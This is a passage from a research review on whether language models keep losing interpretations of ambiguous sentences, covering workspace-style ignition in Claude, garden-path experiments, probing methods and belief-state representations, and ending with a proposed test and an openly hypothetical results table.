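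So a calculation seems to exclude other content, while two ideas can share a token. A lack of room therefore doesn't easily explain why one country wins, because a token that can hold both fruits and farm animals should also be able to hold France and Japan. A more likely reason is that both countries are candidates for the identity of a single word, and a word is normally only one thing.

Even candidates for a single answer don't always exclude one another. When Claude silently counted the characters in a line of 40, the J-lens showed "forty" along with 39, 41, 43, "fifty" and "thirty". When it had to think of an item from a category, the J-lens ranked the possible answers in largely the same order as their output probabilities. Some of the extra numbers may appear only because the J-lens vectors for similar words point in similar directions. Still, these results look more like a ranking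 of candidates than an all-or-none choice.

### What Dehaene and Naccache still require

Dehaene and Naccache first drafted their commentary before Anthropic added the analyses of mixed inputs and double tasks, some of which responded to their questions. In that draft, they accepted that the J-space has a limited capacity but argued that nobody had shown sudden, competitive entry into it. They later added a note about the new results but kept their original verdict that ignition remains to be fully demonstrated.

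They mainly ask for the experiment with images of varying contrast. Activity outside the J-space in early layers should rise steadily with contrast, while the J-space should switch on at a threshold. At the threshold, the responses should fall into two groups. Whether a content is present has to be all-or-none, but they allow its intensity to vary once it has entered, and mention that Claude's representations of emotions vary continuously in strength.

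The experiment with mixed inputs partly meets this request, since the early layers followed the mixture and the later ones didn't. But it varied only the balance between two names, not the total amount of evidence, so Claude received a full-strength input at every value of α. To vary the strength, researchers could mix a single country name with a neutral vector, such as the average of many unrelated words, and find the point at which the name enters the J-space.

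Dehaene and Naccache also want evidence that contents compete for the workspace, so that one content makes it harder for another to enter, as happens when people try to do two things at once. In their view, the lower success with arithmetic points to a system with limited capacity, though the drop was moderate and the limits may not resemble human ones. Combining the two experiments would be a stricter test. If contents compete, a weakened country name should need to be stronger to enter the J-space when Claude is already working on a sum. A network that simply represents each input as well as it can would be less likely to show this effect.

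### Steepness across layers

A different approach is to look for ignition in how quickly information becomes available from one layer to the next. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, trained probes at every layer of 12 models on tasks such as telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Rahbar then fitted an S-shaped curve to the accuracy of the probes:

accuracy at layer ℓ = lowest + (highest − lowest) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

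Here ℓ₀ is the layer at which accuracy is halfway through its rise, and β, the ignition index, is the steepness of that rise. The mean index was 130.0 for ordinary transformers and 68.7 for Mamba, a type of model that has no attention. Rahbar takes this as a sign that attention broadcasts information widely and so produces ignition. When Rahbar shuffled the probes' training labels, the mean fell from 113.1 to 11.8, so the index depends on real information about the sentences.

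But Rahbar's index is based on how the response changes with depth at a fixed stimulus strength, while experiments on ignition measure how the response changes as the stimulus gets stronger. A model could have a steep curve of one kind and a shallow curve of the other. The accuracy is also an average over many sentences, and the tasks involve no rival interpretations.

The numbers are also hard to interpret. By Rahbar's formula, accuracy climbs from 10 to 90 percent of its range over 4.39/β layers, where β is the index. That is 0.03 of a layer for an index of 130.0 and 0.06 for one of 68.7. The data can't distinguish these values because there are no measurements between layers. Of 504 curves, 116 reached the maximum index of 300 that Rahbar had set, although the gap between transformers and Mamba remained when Rahbar left those curves out. The mean for Mamba is also lower than the values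 for both Mamba models, 111.5 and 78.9, which can't be right if it averages the same results.

Rahbar expected from workspace theory that the rise would be steeper in larger models and for stronger inputs, but neither prediction held consistently. Several models had their steepest curves when random blanks replaced many of the words. These weakened inputs could be more useful than the index itself, because varying the input's strength at a fixed layer could let the same probes show whether the evidence for each sentence grows steadily or jumps at a threshold.

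### Whether the winner is used

In workspace theory, winning matters because other processes can then use the winner. He and Wu (2026) developed a test for this in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, using small language models they built around a workspace. One module contains information about who holds each object, and another contains information about where each person is. The two can communicate only through a message that every module receives.

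Suppose the task is to locate the football. In the model's story, Jeff has it and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers replace the first module's message with one from a different story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. If the second module doesn't use the message, the answer is still "room". If it just repeats an answer contained in the message, the answer is "kitchen". If it uses the message only to identify Bill as the holder, then looks up where Bill is in its own story, the answer is "hospital". In the main models, the answer was the equivalent of "hospital" in 97 percent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 percent without the replacement.

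A workspace doesn't guarantee this result. In another design, messages also competed to be broadcast, but one module could read all the facts. When the researchers set everything the modules received from the broadcast to zero, the models still answered 2,017 of 2,048 questions correctly. Modules can also use a broadcast without competition. In the main design, messages compete for a share of the broadcast, and several can get through at once, but when He and Wu gave every message a fixed, equal share, the modules still combined the messages with their own knowledge. Competition for a workspace and use of its contents can therefore each occur without the other, so a study of rival readings has to test for both.

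In the country experiment, Gurnee and colleagues recorded how Claude represented the mixed name at each layer to see whether one country won, but they did not test how Claude used the name afterwards. They could do so by asking Claude for the mixed country's capital. Suppose France has a share of 0.95. If Claude answers "Paris" with near certainty, Japan has little influence on the answer. If "Tokyo" keeps a probability of 20 percent, either the small remainder of Japan still matters or Claude is using information from earlier layers, where the two names were more evenly matched.

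### Choosing what to see in an image

The experiment that Dehaene and Naccache propose would be easier with images, and Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, have adapted the J-lens to models that process both images and text. The question that accompanies an image affects which concepts become readable in the part of the model that produces language. For example, a question about an object's colour brings out the colour more than the object's name. The concepts became readable early in training, and the ability to select the right one for the question developed later.

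This selection is not between rivals, because an object can be both a bicycle and red. The researchers also varied the evidence for a concept in 100 questions about photographs. One question asked about a skateboarding move called a grind. With a blank image and no description, "grind" ranked ninth in the readout. It ranked first with the photograph, with a sentence that named the move, or with both. Image and text always supported the same answer in this experiment. Pairing a photograph of a grind with a sentence that named a different move would create two rivals, and blurring the photograph in small steps would vary the evidence for one of them.

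Huang and Wang also found that a concept spreads over many words. The J-space representation of a bicycle included "bike", "road", "riders" and "handle". Changing a concept along more of these words' directions generally had a stronger effect on the model's answers. Researchers who track one word for each reading might therefore conclude too early that the losing reading has gone.

### From country names to readings

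The J-lens is very well suited to country names because each is a single token that Claude can say. No word stands for the parse in which "the bill" is the object of "signed", and Claude may not need to put this information into the J-space at all. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When Claude only had to continue the passage, it chose an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the top words of the J-lens. The word appeared there when Claude was asked what part of speech would come next. Features outside the J-space also tended to concern grammar and text layout.

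Two parses could therefore coexist outside the J-space and both influence the next word without competing to enter it. That would reconcile Hanna and Mueller's evidence for both parses with the sharp choice between countries. We would also learn little about parsing from the J-space until someone asked the model a question about the sentence.

Word senses are easier to test because the J-lens can show words such as "money" and "river". Researchers could write a series of sentences that increasingly favour the financial sense of "bank", and estimate the probability of that sense in each sentence by sampling many continuations. They could then place each sentence's vector at "bank" on a line from a clearly geographical "bank" (0) to a clearly financial one (1), as in the experiment with the countries. If the positions followed the estimated probabilities, that would mean the model is weighing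 the senses. If they were all close to 0 or 1, that would mean it has chosen one.

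## Do models go on using a reading that the sentence has ruled out?

A model may settle on one reading of a sentence before later words rule it out. To test whether the model then drops that reading, researchers can give it a whole garden-path sentence and ask about the reading that was ruled out. Hanna and Mueller give the example "The boy fed the chicken smiled", which means that somebody fed the boy chicken and he smiled. If a model answers "yes" to "Did the boy feed the chicken?", its first reading may still be influencing it. It might also answer "yes" for other reasons, so researchers need to compare its answers with those it gives after an unambiguous version, such as "The boy who was fed the chicken smiled". People often get such questions wrong too, as Christianson found with the sentence about Anna and the baby.

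### Hunting deer and washing dogs

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, put the same questions to people and to more than 30 language models. They started from sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by "Did the man hunt the deer?", and changed them in three ways:

- They reversed the clauses, which removes the ambiguity.
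- They replaced the noun with a less plausible object, such as "the child".
- They used verbs that make sense without an object, such as "washed", which works like "dressed" in the sentence about Anna.

The study used 45 sets of sentences with verbs like "hunted" and 24 with verbs like "washed". Each person saw one sentence, a word at a time, and answered one question, so nobody could learn from earlier sentences. Ten people answered each question. The models received the sentence and question together, after four worked examples that contained no garden paths. Each model's score is the average probability it gave to the correct answer, which the researchers took to be "no" in every case below.

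| Sentence before the question | People (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Gemma-2-27B (%) | o1-preview (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods | 13.3 | 8.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted | 19.8 | 15.7 | 57.0 | 43.6 |
| While the man hunted the child ran into the woods | 48.0 | 62.0 | 84.5 | 88.9 |
| The child ran into the woods while the man hunted | 56.0 | 82.7 | 92.1 | 91.6 |
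| While the boy washed the dog barked loudly | 30.4 | 22.3 | 71.2 | 91.7 |
| The dog barked loudly while the boy washed | 63.7 | 82.5 | 91.3 | 99.2 |

People correctly answered 95.4 percent of simple questions such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", so they had understood the rest of the sentence. They scored lower on the harder questions than people in Christianson's experiments, who each read many sentences and could adapt to the task.

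Most of the wrong answers about the deer probably reflect a reasonable guess about what the man was hunting, not a misparse. Amouyal and colleagues acknowledge that the accurate answer to whether he hunted the deer is "not necessarily". About 80 percent of people failed to say "no" even when the order of the clauses gave them no reason to misparse the sentence. The ambiguity lowered their score by only 6.5 points, which was not statistically significant. It made no difference to Gemma-2-27B's score. The early reasoning model o1-preview did better on the ambiguous version.

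The sentences about washing are better evidence of a lingering misreading. Here the ambiguity lowered the score by 33 points for people, 60 for GPT-4, 20 for Gemma-2-27B and 7.5 for o1-preview. Guessing from the situation can't easily explain these drops, because both versions describe the same events. But reversing the clauses also separates "washed" from "the dog", so a model that responded to the string "washed the dog" without parsing the sentence would show the same pattern.

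### Newer models and longer reasoning

In a follow-up, *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant tested 31 models, including GPT-5, on four kinds of garden path and three other difficult constructions. GPT-5 averaged 46.8 percent on the garden paths and 93.7 percent on the other constructions, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". Amouyal and colleagues suggest that the other constructions mainly strain working memory, which models have plenty of, while a garden path requires them to discard an interpretation.

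GPT-5's results on the unambiguous controls suggest that this is only part of the explanation. It averaged 64.5 percent on the controls for the four garden paths, so about two thirds of its errors would probably have occurred without any ambiguity. On the sentences about hunting, it scored 32 percent after the garden path and 27 percent after the control. But it scored 65 percent after sentences like "The chef hired last month worked overtime" and 98 percent after the version with "which was hired". Nothing about a chef who works overtime suggests that the answer to the question "Did the chef hire someone?" is "yes", so these errors look much more like a misparse.

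When the researchers raised GPT-5's reasoning effort from low to high, its score rose from 32 to 87 percent on the hunting sentences and from 65 to 94 percent on the sentences like the one about the chef. A model that reasons in text can go back over the sentence and spell out who did what, as a person might when rereading. It can also work out that the question calls for a strictly literal answer, which may explain much of the gain on the hunting sentences. But the smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 28 to 51 points lower on the four garden paths when it reasoned first.

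### Paraphrases and pictures

Because the question itself may revive the discarded reading, Amouyal and colleagues also asked models to split each sentence into two simple ones. A correct answer for the garden-path sentence about the deer is "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." They counted an answer as wrong if "deer" appeared in the same sentence as "hunted".

Nearly all the models scored above 90 percent when the clauses were reversed, and every model did worse on the garden paths. This supports the view that the wrong answers about the deer were mostly guesses, because after the reversed sentence, models answered that the man had hunted the deer but seldom wrote it in a paraphrase. The garden paths do seem to have misled the models, but reversing the clauses also makes the task easier, because the model can cut the sentence at "while".

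The two tests agreed to some extent on individual sentences. For each model, the researchers paired sentences it had paraphrased correctly with sentences it hadn't. On average, the model gave the correct answer to the question a higher probability for the correctly paraphrased sentence in about 70 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

They also had the image generator DALL-E 3 draw the sentences and sorted the pictures by hand. For verbs like "washed", 75 percent of the pictures of garden-path sentences showed the misreading along with the main event, such as a boy washing a dog that is barking. With the clauses reversed, 21 percent did. For verbs like "hunted" with a plausible object, the figure was 80 percent for garden-path sentences and 76 percent with the clauses reversed, so the ambiguity again made little difference. A picture of a man hunting usually has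 to include an animal, and the sentence mentions only one.

### Questions before the end of the sentence

All these tests come after the last word, so they can't show when an interpretation changes. In *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) split each of Christianson's 24 sentences into five parts. The parts of the deer sentence were "While the man hunted", "the deer", "that was brown and graceful", "ran" and "into the woods". After each part, they asked the question and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa.

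After "While the man hunted the deer", LLaMA-2 and Flan-T5 favoured "yes", as expected, and so did GPT-2 by a smaller margin. But none of the models switched to "no" at the next word, "ran", or by the end of the sentence.

Li and colleagues then added a comma after "hunted", which is a better control than reversing the clauses because it keeps the word order the same. LLaMA-2, GPT-2 and Flan-T5 all rejected the misreading significantly more often at the end of these sentences. Only LLaMA-2 switched from "yes" to "no" partway through, at "ran". Before that, it favoured "yes" even though the comma had already ruled out "the deer" as the object of "hunted". It either gave the comma little weight or based its answer on the words "man", "hunted" and "deer".

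The researchers also asked about the correct reading, with questions such as "Did the deer run through the woods?", and every model got these right. But the answer to those questions was "yes", so a model that always answered "yes" would have got them right. A constant preference for "yes" could explain why the models gave so many wrong answers overall, but not the effect of the comma.

Li and colleagues also used a parsing probe on GPT-2 and RoBERTa to check whether, by the end of the sentence, the noun was attached to the second verb instead of the first. In GPT-2 it was in 17 percent of the ambiguous sentences and 50 percent of those with a comma, and in RoBERTa in 46 and 62.5 percent. The probe often failed even on the sentences with a comma, which were never ambiguous, so many of its failures on the ambiguous sentences probably don't come from a lingering misreading either.

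### Models that read in both directions

GPT-2 is a causal model, meaning it reads only from left to right, so its vector at "the deer" can't reflect the later word "ran". RoBERTa's can, because it is a masked model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models* (Baitalik and Datta, 2026) compared the two types on 100 garden-path sentences and matched controls.

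They measured the garden-path effect in surprisal at the disambiguating word. For masked models, they hid each word in turn and calculated its surprisal from all the others. The average effect was 3.09 for causal models and 1.32 for masked ones. For NP/Z sentences, such as the one about the deer, it was 6.18 for causal models and 2.51 for masked ones. The causal averages come from only two models, both versions of GPT-2, because two Pythia models failed the researchers' checks for faulty output. The three masked models differed widely on NP/Z sentences, from 4.33 for RoBERTa to −0.15 for DeBERTa.

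Baitalik and Datta warn that the two kinds of score are not on the same scale. A masked model already has "into the woods" in its input when it predicts "ran", so a small effect there doesn't mean that it recovered quickly from a misreading, because it may never have misread the sentence.

To measure recovery, they also added up the extra surprisal over a stretch of text after the ambiguity. The totals were 4.79 and 4.87 for the two versions of GPT-2 and 0.15 for DeBERTa. In the algorithm they describe, this stretch starts at the disambiguating word, so much of GPT-2's total probably comes from that word. Any extra surprisal on later words might arise because the model is still using the old parse, or because the unexpected word made its predictions less certain in general.

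### Repair and reanalysis

Psycholinguists distinguish two ways of recovering from a misparse, repair and reanalysis. Hanna and Mueller define both for language models by the features a model uses from the disambiguating word onwards. In repair, the model relies on features it computed earlier for particular readings, such as those that mark "the bill" as a subject or an object, though it may select some and ignore others. In reanalysis, the model starts again from features that fit either reading, such as detectors for words or parts of speech, without relying on the reading-specific ones. It may then compute new features for the correct parse.

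To test whether models go on using a ruled-out reading, they wrote two questions for each sentence, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", so a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 percent. Pythia-70m scored exactly that, so they continued with Gemma-2-2b, which correctly answered 83.3 percent of the questions about NP/S sentences and 70.9 percent of those about NP/Z sentences.

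They then searched for the features that most affected Gemma's choice between "yes" and "no", and compared them with those that had affected how it continued unfinished sentences. Of all the features in either set, 0 percent were in both for NP/S and 0.2 percent for NP/Z. Most of the features with the greatest effect on the answers had nothing to do with grammar. Some promoted "yes" and were active on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

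Hanna and Mueller also changed the earlier parse features. Strengthening subject features and switching off object features should have helped Gemma reject the misreading, and doing the opposite should have made it worse at this. Neither change had much effect on Gemma's accuracy. They conclude that Gemma doesn't repair its first parse, because it hardly uses the earlier features. They also conclude that it doesn't reanalyse the sentence the way people are thought to, because the new features it uses aren't grammatical features.

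This evidence is weaker than the near-zero overlap suggests. The parse features accounted for less than a quarter of Gemma's preference in the unfinished sentences, so changing them may have left most of its information about the parse intact. The search may also have missed grammatical features because the questions were balanced. A feature that marks "the deer" as a subject should favour "yes" for "Did the deer run?" and "no" for "Did the man hunt the deer?". If the search averaged each feature's effects over both questions, the effects of this feature would largely cancel out, while a feature that always promotes "yes" would stand out.

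The experiment also examines only how Gemma answers a question, so Gemma might repair the parse when it reaches the disambiguating word and store the result in features that the search didn't find. The overall accuracy doesn't show how often Gemma accepted the misreading, either. A model could reach 70.9 percent by getting every "yes" question right and only 42 percent of the "no" questions right.

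### What a wrong "yes" can show

A wrong "yes" could come from the ruled-out reading, but also from a sensible guess, a general preference for "yes" or a new misreading of the words. Ding also asked models questions about Christianson's sentences, so the table includes that study.

| Other source of a wrong "yes" | Control | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| A guess from what usually happens | An unambiguous version that describes the same events | Amouyal and colleagues (both studies), Li and colleagues, Ding |
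| A guess from what usually happens | Separate results for verbs like "washed" | Amouyal and colleagues (first study) |
| A preference for "yes" | Equal numbers of questions with the answers "yes" and "no" | Hanna and Mueller |
| The question itself suggests the misreading | A task without a question | Amouyal and colleagues (first study) |
| A fresh misreading of the words | Replacing the vectors that may contain the old parse | None for questions |

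Comparing against an unambiguous version also helps control for a preference for "yes", because a constant preference should affect both versions. The comparison works less well when nearly all the answers are already "yes". After the reversed sentence about the deer, people said "no" only 20 percent of the time, which left little room for the ambiguity to lower their score.

A fresh misreading is the hardest of these explanations to rule out. When a model reads the question, it can attend to the vector it computed earlier at "the deer", which may still mark the noun as the object of "hunted". In that case, the first parse has lingered. But the model can also attend to the words "hunted" and "deer" and may combine them into the same misreading again. Both processes would produce the same answer. People in these experiments had to answer from memory because they could no longer see the sentence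 when the question appeared.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by replacing the vector at "the deer" with the one from the version with a comma. This would remove the old parse but leave the word for the model to misread. If "yes" then became much less likely, the old parse was probably responsible. Ding made this replacement to study how a garden path affects the structure of later sentences, but not to study answers to questions.

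Ding's other results suggest that the wrong answers and the discarded parse's influence on later text have different causes. Models wrongly said "yes" much more often after the garden paths than after the versions with a comma, and more often still when the ambiguous part was longer, as people do. But the sentences that got the most wrong answers were not the ones whose discarded parse most influenced later text. In the ten models that answered the control questions correctly, the correlation between the two ranged from −0.30 to 0.15. Noise is unlikely to explain this, because each measure gave consistent results when Ding split the data in half. A model may therefore correctly answer "no" while the discarded parse still influences what it writes next.

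## Can the losing reading still be decoded after disambiguation?

In a model that reads only from left to right, whether the losing reading can still be decoded depends on which word is probed. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the vector at "deer" depends only on the words up to that point. If a probe at "deer" finds the object reading before the model reaches "ran", it will find it just as strongly afterwards, for as long as the text stays in the model's context. To learn what the model does with the losing reading after disambiguation, researchers have to probe "ran" and the words that follow it.

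### Storage at earlier positions

The encoding stored at "deer" shouldn't be called unconscious processing. In workspace theory, unconscious processors are active, and content they don't pass on can fade or lose to a competitor. Once the model has moved past "deer", it does no further computation at that position, so the vector there doesn't fade or compete with anything. The model stores every other word the same way in every layer, including details that were never candidates for anything, so if storage counted as unconscious processing, the whole context would count too.

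The stored vector can still influence later computation, because attention at later words can draw on it. That influence has to pass through the vectors at those words, which are the first the model computes with the deciding evidence available. If a probe finds the object reading at "woods", the model has either carried it forward or worked it out again after "ran" ruled it out.

### Models that can revise

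A model that reads in both directions has no fixed record of this kind. In *When Only Time Will Tell*, Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024) gave BERT sentences one word at a time and had it reprocess the sentence so far after each new word, so every earlier word got a new vector at every step.

Madureira and colleagues conclude that BERT commits to the wrong parse early and then revises it. In "This is the public service", "public" looks like a noun until "service" turns it into a modifier. In sentences like this, the second noun moved the first noun's vector in BERT's last layer by a cosine distance of almost 0.41. In control sentences, the next word moved a vector by 0.34 on average. The researchers also tracked how far each vector was from its state at the end of the sentence, using sentences like "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention". As BERT read "the grant",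 the vector for "noticed" was further from its final state than in the same sentence with "that" after "noticed". This difference had almost disappeared one word after "gained".

This shows that BERT changes its earlier vectors, but not that it removes the losing reading. The distance to the final state is zero at the end of any sentence, so the difference between the two versions must also be zero there. If BERT's final vector for "noticed" still contained a trace of the object reading, this measure would not detect it.

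Madureira and colleagues also compared the ambiguous and control versions in models that can't revise. In GPT-2, the vectors differed in the middle layers but were almost the same in the last one, while in OPT, a similar model, the difference remained. *Garden-Path Traversal in GPT-2* (2022) found that distances between vectors reveal potential garden paths that surprisal misses because the sentence never takes the unexpected turn. Distances can reveal that an ambiguity has had some effect, but they don't identify which reading caused it.

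### What a good predictor would keep

If a model weighs readings only to predict text, it should stop representing a reading once that reading no longer helps. The theory of optimal prediction makes this precise with hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and produce a token at each step. An observer who sees only the tokens can do no better than keep a probability for each hidden state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state. When token x appears, the belief state η changes to

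η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state while producing x. The 1 is a column of ones, which adds up the results so that the new probabilities sum to one. If the hidden states are two readings and neither can turn into the other, this is the calculation that gave the object reading a weight of 0.03 after "was" in the earlier example.

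In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on such processes. For one process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. Linear regression recovered this pattern from the transformer's 64-dimensional final-layer vectors. When the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern disappeared.

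Another of their processes produces two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor needs it for the third. The transformer kept distinctions like this, which matter only for later tokens. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but matched differences in next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The researchers couldn't recover the belief states from the final layer alone and had to combine the vectors from all layers. So a good predictor should keep a losing reading for as long as it could affect any later word, though the reading may disappear from the last layers before the middle ones.

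In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), belief states usually correspond to the smallest representation that allows the best possible prediction. A model that kept only this minimum would lose all trace of a reading that could no longer affect its predictions. But a trained transformer may keep more than it needs, so a leftover trace would not rule out a role for prediction.

Some of this also holds for ordinary language models. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six of them sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, without further training. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99. When the researchers replaced the belief state encoded at the last ten letters with another, the models' predictions shifted to match the new one. But high probe scores can mislead, since in three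 of the four families of process, related probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before it.

These sequences of letters have no grammar or meaning. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, came closer to real language by having one model write English while steering its activations in one of eight directions, which changed about every 20 tokens. A small transformer trained on this text learned to track the hidden direction. A probe of its best layer identified the current direction 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for an ideal observer who knew how the text was produced.

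Jerpelea warns that just after a change, the activations may still reflect the previous direction for a few tokens. An ideal observer would also be slow to switch, because each token carried only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A disambiguating word can carry far more evidence. In the earlier example, "was" was 300 times as probable on the subject reading as on the object reading, which is 5.7 nats from one word. Good prediction would therefore be a poor explanation if the losing reading were still strong several words after that.

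### The closest test so far

No published study appears to have trained a probe for a losing reading and tracked that reading word by word after disambiguation. For word senses, Scott and colleagues leave to future work even whether a probe can read the sense at each layer. For parses, Ding comes closest by testing whether an abandoned parse affects the next sentence.

The idea comes from a 2006 experiment by van Gompel and colleagues, in which people read a garden-path sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They gave the verb an object in 33.6 percent of completions, compared with 29.1 percent when the first sentence had a comma. Ding gave models a garden-path sentence and then measured whether they preferred to make "the baby" an object ("While the nurse washed the baby,") or not ("While the nurse washed, the baby").

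A missing comma or a particular verb could also affect this preference, so Ding used four versions of the first sentence. Two had "hunted", which can take an object, and two had "slept", which can't. One of each pair had a comma after the verb. If each term is the average preference for an object after that version, in log odds, the influence of the abandoned parse is

residue = (hunted, no comma − slept, no comma) − (hunted, comma − slept, comma)

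The residue averaged 0.72 nats, enough to double the odds of an object. It was 76 percent as large as the effect of a sentence in which "the deer" really was the object. It was positive in all 22 models in this experiment, and the confidence interval excluded zero in 21 of them. On 48 sets of sentences that Ding had held back, the median was 0.36 nats, and on Christianson's sentences it was 1.05. When 12 of the models wrote their own completions, the residue was an increase of about 5 percentage points in the share of completions with an object.

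Ding also tested simpler explanations, including whether the models had just learned that this writer leaves out commas. Most of the effect depended on having a noun that could be the object of "hunted". It was weaker in "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", where "they" can't be the object. To test whether the models were responding to the string "hunted the deer", Ding used "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", which has the same string but grammatically rules out the object reading. The median residue there was only 12 percent of the original, though it was 45 percent in Llama-3.1-70B and over half in two Qwen models. In those three models, part of the residue may come from neighbouring words rather than a parse of the whole sentence.

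In the replacement experiment described earlier, replacing the vectors at "the deer" with those from the comma version removed 63 percent of the residue on average across nine models, and about 99 percent in the two largest. Doing the same at "ran into the woods" removed none of it on average. The abandoned parse therefore seems to reach later text mainly through the stored vector at the noun. In two models, replacing that vector only in the upper half of the layers had no effect, so its influence on later words must come from the lower half.

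This use of the stored parse is hard to explain as good prediction. The writer has just used "hunted" without an object, which is no reason to expect more objects in the next sentence. But Ding also found that the more surprising the disambiguating word was, the less strongly the models predicted an object in another garden-path sentence. Replacing the vectors at "ran into the woods" strengthened that prediction in all nine models, so these words seem to carry information against the object reading.

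Keeping some of that information would help a model predict later text, because a writer who has omitted one comma may well omit the next. After garden-path sentences, up to 29 percent of the models' completions were also garden-path sentences without a comma, compared with at most 2.4 percent after the versions with a comma. A probe meant to detect the losing reading could instead be detecting information about how the sentence was written.

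Ding's probes examined the noun and not the words after "ran", so they don't show whether the object reading is decodable at those words. Another of Ding's experiments suggests that rejected content can at least reach later positions. Models read "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and then completed "To confirm, the meeting is on". In eight of nine models, "Thursday" was more probable relative to "Monday" than after a control text that mentioned Thursday for a different event. Ding then blocked attention between selected positions. In six models, the effect survived when the final answer couldn't attend to the first statement, but vanished when no later position could attend to it. In those models, the old value had therefore reached the answer through the words in between, including the correction. Whether a rejected parse reaches later positions in the same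 way is unknown.

### Decodable is not the same as used

If a probe did find the object reading at "woods", researchers would first have to check that the probe hadn't learned to produce the answer by itself. The usual check, training a copy of the probe on random labels that it can only memorise, is called a control task. Hewitt and Liang introduced it in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), along with this measure:

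selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with 90 percent accuracy on the real task and 85 percent on the control has a selectivity of only 5 points, so much of its success could come from memorising. If it scores 55 percent on the control, the selectivity is 35 points, which is much better evidence that the vectors contain the property. In the paper, linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

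Control tasks don't rule out that the probe is detecting a related property. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models texts in which people put objects into boxes, moved them and took them out. Probes could partly recover what a box had contained earlier. But the earlier and final contents overlapped, so a probe could do this even if the model kept no record of the earlier state. Similarly, a probe for the losing parse might succeed because both parses contain "hunted" and "the deer".

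Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method of removing a property from a model's vectors and measuring how the output changes. In BERT, a property's importance to the task was not correlated with how well a probe could read it.

Tang and colleagues found a clear example in CodeLlama-13B of information that could be decoded from two places but that the model used in only one. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", a probe could decode the jar's removal from the vector at "jar" and from the one at the box number. Erasing this information at "jar" made the model list the jar again when asked what the box contained, but erasing it at the box number did not.

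Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, studied conversations in which a user changed a preference several times. When the model wrongly answered with an old preference, the current one could still be decoded. A probe at the answer position gave it an average probability of 84.8 percent in a Qwen model and 82.2 percent in a Llama model, compared with at most 6.4 percent with shuffled labels. Of the Qwen model's attention to old and current preferences, the share on old ones was 19.4 percentage points higher when the answer was wrong.

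Removing a property can also give a false negative. If researchers erase the object reading at "woods", the model can recover it from "deer" at the next word. Similarly, when Balcells and colleagues changed belief states in early layers, later layers often restored the original predictions. Researchers therefore need to intervene in several layers and at all the later words, and compare the effect with that of removing a random direction.

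### A decisive test

"While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib" is a good sentence for testing persistence because its losing reading, that Anna dressed the baby, isn't a plausible inference from the correct reading.

Researchers could train a probe on unambiguous sentences such as "While Anna dressed the baby, the dog played in the crib" and "While Anna dressed near the baby, the dog played in the crib". Anna dresses the baby only in the first. The probe's input would be the vectors at "played in the crib", where the words are the same in both. The training set would need varied wording so that the probe couldn't rely on the word "near", and the researchers would test the probe on new verbs and check its selectivity.

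They would then apply the probe to each word of the garden-path sentence from "played" onwards. The baseline would be "While Anna dressed, the baby played in the crib", in which the comma excludes the losing reading from the start. Versions with "slept" would control for the missing comma, as in Ding's experiment. Finally, they would set the activation along the probe's direction to its average in the baseline sentences at each word from "played" to "crib", and ask the model whether Anna dressed the baby.

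The table gives invented results. The scores are log odds, so positive scores favour the losing reading and negative ones count against it.

| Result | Score at "played" | Score at "in" | Score at "crib" | "Yes" before removal (%) | "Yes" after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline with a comma | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | 12 | 12 |
| Decay to baseline | 0.0 | −1.5 | −2.0 | 12 | 12 |
| Persistence without use | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12 | 12 |
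| Suppression below baseline | −1.0 | −3.5 | −4.0 | 5 | 12 |

**Decay to baseline** would favour the view that the model is only predicting text. That view also predicts that the score should fall faster when the disambiguating word is more decisive. Decay could also be consistent with workspace theory, since rejected content may fade, and old topics quickly disappeared from Claude's J-space when a list changed category. But decay alone would give no reason to assume a workspace.

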